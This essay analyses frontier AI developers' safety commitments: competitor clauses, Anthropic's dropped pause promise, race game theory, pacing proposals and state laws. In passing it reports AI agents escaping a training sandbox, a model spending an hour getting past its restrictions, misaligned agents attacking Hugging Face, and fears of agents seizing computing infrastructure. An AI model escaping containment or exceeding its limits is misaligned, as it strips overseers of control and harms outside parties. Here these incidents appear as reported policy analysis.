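Anyone could check whether OpenAI had made the acknowledgement. Confirming that the landscape has changed requires knowing how dangerous the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Outsiders can test a released model's filters by attacking them, but they can't see how the rival guards its weights or how quickly it bans malicious users. An evaluator with access to both companies could judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were still stronger than the rival's, as it promised, but keeping that promise would mean little if the rival had almost no safeguards.

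The promise not to increase overall risk is the hardest to check. OpenAI would make this assessment itself, and the assessment would get easier to pass as more companies relaxed their safeguards. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting useful help from any one weakly protected model, independently of the others. A second weak model raises the attacker's overall chance from 50% to 75%, a third to about 88% and a fourth to about 94%. The fourth company can honestly report that it added only about 6 percentage points, even though the attacker would have had no such help if all four had kept their safeguards. Restoring its safeguards later would lower the risk by the same 6 points, so the company would have little reason to be the first to do so.

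### Provisions at other companies

Anthropic had an exception of this kind from the start. According to GovAI's history of the exception, in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Siméon Campos criticised this "white knight clause". The second version of the policy was much broader. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

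An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the exception with three promises. Two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet the threshold for automated research.

| Provision | Condition | What follows | If evidence about rivals is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may relax its requirements | Requirements stay |
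| Anthropic, second version | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, and presses the US government to act | Requirements stay |
| Anthropic since 2026, when it leads | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | No promise to delay |
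| Anthropic since 2026, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Anthropic matches or exceeds their level of safety, and delays if necessary | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic since 2026, when a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it works better and costs Anthropic no more | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it | No promise |

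GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals were careless, but now starts with more modest ones, which it raises if its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Without that information, it no longer defaults to the stricter safeguards, as the last column of the table shows.

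The appendix also contains no promise for a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. For such a race, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says only that the company "would strongly consider" pausing, which gives outsiders no definite commitment to hold it to.

These promises may soon matter in practice. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, based on what it expected from future models. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, whether it must delay depends on how close OpenAI and Google DeepMind are to building one, and on how well they could defend the safety of theirs.

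Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, built a comparison with other tools into the threshold itself. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that added nothing to what other available tools made possible would stay below it.

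No developer is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic never had to use its old exception, because it rewrote the promise first. If OpenAI keeps to its conditions, the public will know when it invokes its clause. A comparison with rivals that is built into a threshold is harder to notice, because the company reports only that its model is below the threshold.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

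On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, along with several narrower commitments. It had committed to protecting the weights of its more capable future models against theft by powerful states, and it changed this to a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped its promise that, for AI able to do the work of a junior researcher, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept the safeguards already in place.

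Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others went on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. But Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the July 2026 version of the policy still says so. The company therefore gave up its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

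GovAI mentions a second reason, the pressure that Karnofsky had described not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the argument relies partly on the danger that other companies pose anyway, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with theirs. It must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't reach it.

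The new policy also provides for outside review in some cases. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions. They have 30 days to write a public assessment, in which they are free to criticise the company. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

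Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and GovAI's Williams and Freund partly agree. They point out that the old exception had made every commitment conditional in principle, so a pause was never guaranteed. But many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. On their account, Anthropic's reputation benefited from this misunderstanding, though the company had always reserved the freedom it later used. The complaint about trust is therefore stronger than the complaint that Anthropic violated its own terms.

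Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but later came to see it more favourably. They considered three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, which it believed would leave it behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

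They still see a loss, because a pause by a leading company would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends a release will not have the same effect. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's original policy will weaken theirs without adding its new reports. A later promise from Anthropic to match careful rivals is also worth less if those rivals expect the company to revise it under pressure.

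### A model with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to keep strong safeguards (careful) or weaken them to move faster (relaxed). The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better. Company A's result comes first in each pair.

| | Company B careful | Company B relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Company A careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Company A relaxed | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies do best if both are careful. Being careful alone is the worst result, because the company takes on the burden of caution and the danger arrives anyway. Each should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p if it is careful and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it relaxes. Being careful is better if p is above one half.

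Suppose two companies each promise to be careful as long as the other is. If they can see each other's safeguards, each finds the other careful and has no reason to change. If they can't, the result depends on what they promised to do without evidence. Both will remain careful if each promised to stay strict until it has proof that the other is careless, but the same two companies, with the same aims, will both remain relaxed if each promised to wait for proof that the other is careful. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old exception keep the company strict until it has proof of a rival's carelessness. The delays that Anthropic now promises depend on proof of a rival's care, although Anthropic keeps a minimum set of safeguards in any case.

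These numbers may understate the gain from relaxing. If relaxing while the rival stays careful brings a large commercial advantage, it might be worth 4 instead of 2. Relaxing is then better in any single round whatever the rival does, so a conditional promise works only if the rival notices a breach and responds. Suppose the race lasts ten quarters. Two careful companies earn 30 each. A company that relaxes at the start earns 4 a quarter until the rival notices and relaxes too, then 1 a quarter. If the rival takes k quarters to respond, the company's total is 4k + (10 − k), or 10 + 3k, which exceeds 30 only if k is at least 7.

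Even quick detection can't protect against a company that relaxes its safeguards in the last few quarters of the race, because that company gains its advantage before its rival can respond. Conditional promises are therefore least reliable when the companies think one of them is about to win for good.

Companies can also relax because they misjudge each other. Suppose each company has a 5% chance every quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has relaxed, and then relaxes in response. The chance that neither makes this mistake in ten quarters is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the companies would probably end up relaxing even though neither had cheated. With a 1% error rate, the chance of avoiding a mistake rises to about 82%. OpenAI's promise to confirm rigorously that the landscape has changed before it responds is valuable because it can reduce these errors.

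Real companies can attack a rival's released model and read its published test results, but they know much less about the rival's internal monitoring or its models still in training. The events of 2026 suggest that much of the danger arises in these less visible areas.

### When a detected danger becomes a reason to go on

A capability trigger is supposed to make a developer add safeguards or delay when it finds evidence of danger. A competitor clause can make the same evidence a reason to continue. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help novices make a biological weapon. If a careless rival is a few months behind, the developer can reason that the same ability will soon be available without safeguards, so stopping would give up its lead without preventing the harm. Stronger evidence of danger then makes it seem more important that a careful company stays ahead.

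In the earlier chain of probabilities, r, the chance of an adequate response, can fall even when people see the sign and trace it early. Better tests don't help in this case, because the developer already believes the results. Anthropic's policy openly provides for such a case. Its Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the danger from the industry as a whole. The same report could therefore contain both a warning and a decision to continue.

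This reasoning can be right. Continuing may reduce the risk if the rival would cause the harm anyway and the careful company uses its lead to build defences or improve safety methods. This requires that the careful company's presence prevent more harm than its own model adds, and that a pause wouldn't change what the rival does. Neither is easy to establish. If the rival is continuing for the same reason, each company is citing a danger that the other could help to remove.

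*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the most developed case for staying in the race. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is possible and market forces push its rivals to copy it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

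This kind of pressure probably works well for practices that job applicants and customers can observe, such as publishing a safety policy. It is less likely to work for a long delay, which might hurt a rival far more than losing a few recruits would. Anthropic's rewrite suggests this, since the company concluded that its example would not be enough to get others to meet its most demanding standards.

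### Proposals to slow down together

The companies' employees asked for a collective approach before their leaders did. In July 2026, 1,134 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Constantin. It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter addressed a weakness of conditional promises, which is that a company can't safely agree to slow down unless it can tell whether the others have.

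Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

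He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, including to its training processes.
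2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

The evaluators are meant to make the other steps verifiable. In the two-developer model, they would make each company more confident that the other is careful and shorten the time a breach goes unnoticed. Banks already have a similar arrangement, in which government supervisors sometimes work inside them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators.

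Limits on progress are harder to arrange privately. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can be breaking the law even if they have good reasons.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In his reply, reported by Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. He later told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

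In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection applies most strongly to limits the companies would set among themselves, and less to independent evaluators, provided the companies can't choose them freely or suppress their findings.

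On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

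The accord sets the same terms for all six companies, so none of them gives up an advantage by complying. But it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who reports only to a company's board also gives that company's rivals no reassurance.

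In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would go further. It would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a rival could increase its effective compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 while one company waited alone. If every company waited, the wait would not put any of them behind the others. Amodei still rejects a general pause, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

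David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. Rules limited to the biggest developers, such as those Anthropic has proposed elsewhere, largely avoid imposing such costs on smaller firms. A speed limit could still preserve the lead of the top companies, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could make this less likely by letting companies that are behind catch up to the frontier before the limit applies to them. Even if Sacks is right, the rules could still reduce risk, since a rule can benefit both the public and the company that asked for it.

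The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI proposed on November 30 would hold all developers to the same condition for continuing. In the original post, OpenAI says competition is useful because it drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. But Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They say shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

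They also say that in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". This is some evidence that a developer will stop without waiting for its rivals, at least when it expects to fix the problem, though a long delay would be a harder test.

Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Limits that can loosen do depend heavily on the judgment of whoever assesses the safeguards. In October, after Altman presented several industry proposals to his employees, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had warned that getting all the frontier developers to agree on one would be difficult.

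OpenAI did make itself easier to observe when Pachocki published its internal perplexity scores, although they also give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanks the company for sharing them despite this disadvantage. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to agree on a common method before they could use such scores to check one another. Larsen and colleagues judged a simple freeze on perplexity for a few months to be a good idea but weaker than other pacing proposals.

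### Rules that bind rivals alike

A law can change the two-developer game by making rivals' safeguards visible or by penalising the company that relaxes. If a penalty reduced the result of relaxing by 2 in the original table, each company would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, and neither would need to trust the other.

American state laws mostly do the first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A fine that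 small wouldn't deter a company that expected a large advantage from relaxing its safety commitments, although the publicity might.

Illinois has gone further on verification. Its law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, so the danger Amodei described could arrive before the first one if his estimate of 6 to 12 months is right.

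A European Union code of practice details how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. GovAI notes that the code expects companies to produce safety and security reports broadly similar in content to Anthropic's Risk Reports. These reports help a regulator compare companies, but rivals benefit only from the parts that become public.

These laws largely let developers choose their own safeguards, so a company may be able to comply even if its voluntary policy contains a competitor clause. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy don't automatically become legal obligations.

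By the summer of 2026, according to Platformer, the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. This came closer than the state laws to penalising a company that relaxes its safeguards, because a developer that refused could not release its model. The condition applied to both companies, so neither could gain an advantage over the other by offering the unrestricted abilities first. But conditions on release don't cover models that a company uses only internally. If officials negotiate the conditions one model at a time, a developer also can't know whether its rival will face the same one next time.

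## Whether the assumption is believed because it is convenient

A developer that expects to notice danger in time can keep building and selling models until it does. Critics suspect that developers adopted this belief because it lets them continue doing business, and that they would have read the same evidence more sceptically if it had required them to stop. Critics could be right about why developers hold the belief even if the belief is true.

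### Three versions of the charge

The harshest version of this criticism is that developers don't believe what they say. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 text on safety felt like "marketing" and gave the company an excuse to release models without properly isolating and checking them first. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi quotes him as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the employees benefited hugely from giving that impression, and he would be surprised if they had been deceived themselves.

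A milder version is motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely hold a belief but examine it less strictly because it suits them. MIRI's response to OpenAI comes close to making this charge. Its author argues that OpenAI often makes decisions its own earlier views would have condemned, so it needed to change its mind about something to justify them. The author also argues that OpenAI applies a double standard by passing over well-known arguments that things could go wrong while relying on unproven assumptions about how they could go right. Brundage's worry about the burden of proof fits this version too. So does Jan Leike's complaint, when he left OpenAI in 2024, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had co-led the company's team on the long-term risks of superintelligence.

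The third version is selection. A company that expected danger to arrive without warning would have stopped or never started, so it wouldn't be at the frontier. Suppose the true chance of a usable warning is 60%, and companies' honest estimates are spread evenly between 40% and 80%. If only those with estimates above 70% keep building, the remaining companies will put the chance at 75% on average. As a group they will be too optimistic, even though none of them was dishonest or biased.

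No critic cited here states the selection version in full, but Ruben Bloom, whom Zvi also quotes, comes closest. In 2022, Anthropic employees told Bloom that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI, but later they pointed to the scaling policy instead. Bloom says he had predicted that competition would erode perhaps all such commitments. Selection can also affect who stays at a company. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. If the most worried people leave, those who remain will find it easier to agree that the risks are manageable.

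Campaigners for a pause often don't say whether they think the companies are insincere. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, complains in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that companies acknowledge great risks and keep racing. Both insincere companies and sincere ones that feared being overtaken would do that.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

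MIRI's author compares OpenAI's principle of "embracing uncertainty" with two advertisements. In 1954, American tobacco companies argued that the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. In 1997, the oil company Mobil wrote that science would probably provide more answers about global warming within a decade. In both cases, the advertisers had products to sell and presented gaps in the science as a reason not to act yet.

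The comparison is apt in one respect. Releasing a product and learning from its use works badly when the harm takes years to appear, even if the seller is honest. By 1954 people had been smoking cigarettes for decades, so the industry had plenty of experience from real use. But lung cancer usually appears many years after a person starts smoking, and by the time the evidence was clear, millions of people smoked.

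The comparison with tobacco companies is weaker on candour. The companies disputed that their product was dangerous, whereas OpenAI says its product could do catastrophic harm and has published reports of its own models misbehaving. The comparison therefore supports MIRI's complaint about the standard of proof much better than it supports a charge of lying.

### What convenience does and doesn't show

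A drug company profits from believing that its drug works, and many drugs do work. Regulators ask for trials that outsiders can check, rather than concluding from the profit that the drug is useless.

A simple calculation shows how much to discount a developer's endorsement of a belief it needs. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that danger will give warning signs before it becomes catastrophic. Suppose also that an independent expert would endorse that belief 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The expert's endorsement would raise your estimate to 80%. If a developer that needs the belief would endorse it 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false, its endorsement would raise your estimate only to about 53%. You would learn very little from the developer's endorsement, but it would give you no reason to lower your estimate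 below 50%.

A statement against the developer's interest is much stronger evidence than one that serves it. If the same developer rejected the belief, your estimate would fall to 25%. By this logic, Pachocki's admission that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning deserves more weight than the company's reassurances.

Profit can't be the whole explanation for the belief, because some people without a model to sell also expect early signs of danger. Paul Christiano, who wasn't working for a developer in 2023, was one of them.

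### What each version predicts

Insincere developers would hide evidence of danger where they could and pay for safeguards only where outsiders would notice. Developers who believe the assumption because it suits them would keep rules that demand little, decide close calls in their own favour, and loosen demanding rules as models approached the thresholds that trigger them. If the belief is common because companies that doubt it fall behind, no company at the frontier will have stopped development for long, however honest its staff are. Developers who hold the belief honestly and on good evidence would tighten their rules as well as loosen them, and make large sacrifices when the rules required it.

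| Question | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies add safeguards before they have proof of danger? | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so in 2025 | Evidence against insincerity |
| Do they publish evidence against themselves? | OpenAI described its long-horizon model's failures; Anthropic searched old transcripts and disclosed four serious incidents | Evidence against insincerity |
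| Do their public and private statements match? | Anthropic published a research speed-up of "less than two" but privately thought it plausible that the figure exceeded two | Some evidence of insincerity, but fits motivated reasoning better |
| Do rules loosen as models approach them? | Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 and later dropped its promise to pause; OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra | Mostly fits motivated reasoning |
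| Do companies bear real costs? | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed Astra | Evidence against insincerity; too small a cost to test the other versions |
| Do they act on early signs? | OpenAI's staff saw related behaviour three times before the Hugging Face attack and didn't prevent it | Fits motivated reasoning, but also poor organisation |
| Has a frontier developer stopped for long? | None has | Fits selection and motivated reasoning, but also an honest view that nothing yet required it |

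The mismatch between Anthropic's public and private statements looks bad, but the public knows about it because Anthropic gave METR the private version and let METR describe the difference. A company trying to deceive the public would be very unlikely to have done that. People who wanted the answer to be below two, and had an estimate just below two, could easily have published "less than two" without thinking it was misleading.

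In the Hugging Face case, staff who let a test continue may have wanted the alarm to be unimportant, or they may not have known what their colleagues had seen. OpenAI's account supports the second explanation, but OpenAI is not a neutral source.

### What the policies oblige companies to do

A company that wanted to decide each case as it arose would write a policy with few firm duties. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the provisions of OpenAI's policy by strength, from those that allow an action to those that encourage, request or demand it. They found provisions requesting tests for parts of only three of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT, and no provisions demanding tests. The chief executive also controls the resources for testing.

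The paper is right that outsiders can't force OpenAI to do anything under the framework. But its scheme counts a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and a company can work around any policy it enforces on itself. Every voluntary framework would probably fail this test, so the result is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives in particular. OpenAI also tests for many risks that its framework leaves out, as the paper acknowledges. The delay to Astra in 2026 shows that the company will sometimes follow the framework when nobody compels it to.

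Comparisons between companies are more revealing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Siméon Campos, one of the paper's writers, has criticised these policies since 2023. The researchers caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

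They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. It would reach 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. Governance here includes measures such as internal audits and a senior officer responsible for risk, which banks and nuclear operators have long had. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Developers can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks, but that doesn't explain those scores.

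A company that sincerely counted on noticing danger would want a way to notice dangers it hadn't thought of. But nine of the twelve companies scored zero for written commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. Some of the companies' searches and monitoring in 2026 went further than their written policies.

Stelling and colleagues also listed places where two companies had weakened their commitments. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI research and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Neither company gave clear reasons. Because the list covers only weakened commitments, it can't show whether most changes went that way. Google DeepMind has also extended its policy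 to new dangers, such as manipulation. Wider coverage with looser promises is roughly what motivated reasoning would produce, since describing another danger is easier than promising to stop for it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks the companies similarly. Seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the published policies, which let companies proceed despite some risks but include no plan to release systems regardless of the danger.

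The index relies mostly on public information, and the institute admits that it often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks partly for disagreeing with campaigners.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Dent (2026) was among those who repeated the story, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The timing looked damning because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier and the company was preparing to sell shares.

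*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied splitting up the team. A spokesperson told Constantin that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle different dangers, so they mainly dispute whether that arrangement is still a team.

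Dividing the work by subject could make it harder to connect scattered signs, and the failure to connect them was what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack. A single head of safety could make up for this by putting the signs together. OpenAI also concluded that Astra might be Critical about a week after the supposed closure, so it could still carry out its most demanding assessment. The episode is therefore weak evidence for the charge. The same month, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported the departures of OpenAI's head of ethics and head of safety systems, but these are also ambiguous, since people leave companies for many reasons.

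### The money at stake

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Public shareholders lose money if news of a safety delay lowers the share price. Many of the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold presumably own shares too.

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts could call the company too slow if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first. But Morningstar points out that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that a failure could bring lawsuits and lose customers' trust. The company therefore has a financial reason to prevent visible, embarrassing failures, but much less financial reason to guard against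 a rare catastrophe that may never happen or that a rival might cause anyway.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observes that Anthropic had a binding commitment when investors valued it at $183 billion and no longer had it when they valued it at $380 billion. The commentator concedes that a timeline can't reveal intentions. It can't isolate the effect of money either, because over the same period the models became more capable and the safeguards the commitment required became harder to build. Even so, at the later valuation, a safety delay that took 5% off the company's value would cost its owners $19 billion.

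Anthropic has also accepted a commercial loss on principle, giving up a Pentagon contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In late February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, effectively blacklisting it. According to SAN, the defence secretary said this was because Amodei had refused to remove safeguards from the company's model. This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses for some of their convictions, but this conviction was not about whether catastrophes give warning, and the company dropped its promise to pause in the same month.

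### The developers' defence

Apart from any wishful thinking, developers have good reasons to build frontier models. Researchers can't study a failure in a model that doesn't exist. If they had experimented only on the weaker models of 2025, they would not have seen a model spend an hour getting past its restrictions to post its work, or hundreds of agents joining an attack. Defences against such behaviour, including the new monitors, came from people who could work with the models directly. Outside researchers have contributed a great deal too, but only after a developer built the model and gave them access.

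If careful companies withdrew, others would probably carry on. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest this would matter, because Anthropic and xAI are just over two grade points apart on a scale of about four. The safety researcher davidad, quoted by Zvi, thinks voluntary slowdowns were a reasonable idea in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement. He no longer considers that plausible and believes racing now gives most people alive today the best chance of a good outcome. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed with the first part and said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

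Safeguards are also expensive. A company without large revenues couldn't keep monitoring its models or searching its old transcripts as extensively as OpenAI and Anthropic now do.

These arguments have weaknesses. A company can study a model without selling it, although it would then need other funding. Revenue can fund safety work but doesn't ensure that a company will spend it that way. Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's former long-term safety team told Fortune that the company never gave the team the 20% of its computing power that it had promised. And every company can see itself as the careful one. The Future of Life Institute notes that when Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a possible pause in 2026, each made its support conditional on others stopping too.

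If the argument about careless rivals is sound, a company should keep building even if it thinks danger may arrive without warning, because staying out would be worse. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from its decision to continue whether it trusts its ability to detect danger. A developer that relies on this argument ought to say so openly, as Anthropic has begun to do, rather than reassure the public by expressing a confidence in early warnings that played no part in its decision.

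### When warnings are convenient too

Some critics instead suspect that developers exaggerate the danger. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack "doubles as an advertisement" for a model so capable that it hacked a real company by accident, though she doesn't think OpenAI staged the attack. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes the industry's grandest claims at face value.

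Klonick's main concern is regulation. The day after the announcement, two members of Congress proposed a law requiring large developers to be able to shut down their systems. She thinks this addresses the danger of a machine that is too powerful, when the incident showed that a company had lowered its own safeguards and failed to contain a test. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing and liability for harm to outsiders. David Sacks voices a cruder form of the same suspicion when he alleges regulatory capture.

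Platformer's columnist, who is engaged to an Anthropic employee, calls the idea that the incident was a marketing stunt ridiculous. He points out that OpenAI lost control of its models, which hacked a partner, and that the company took days to notice. He warns that "follow the money" can lead people into conspiracy theories, as when climate deniers say that scientists are only after funding. He is more receptive to the idea that OpenAI gains from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubts that the gain outweighs the damage of being unable to control them.

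His warning also applies to the original charge. If both alarm and reassurance are convenient for a developer, convenience can explain anything it says. The charge is informative only when it identifies a specific message. The most convenient message for a developer is that its models are extraordinarily powerful and that it will catch any serious danger in time. The claim about power attracts customers and investors, and the claim about catching danger lets the company keep selling to them. Outsiders should therefore be most sceptical of the second claim, and Klonick's audits would be a good way to check it.

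### How much of the charge the evidence supports

There is little evidence that companies are only pretending to believe they will detect danger in time. They have added safeguards before they had proof of danger, published embarrassing failures and shown outsiders documents that contradicted their public statements. Some of their claims have been misleading, and Anthropic let people believe that its promise to pause was firmer than it was. But this is far from showing that its leaders secretly expect danger to come without warning.

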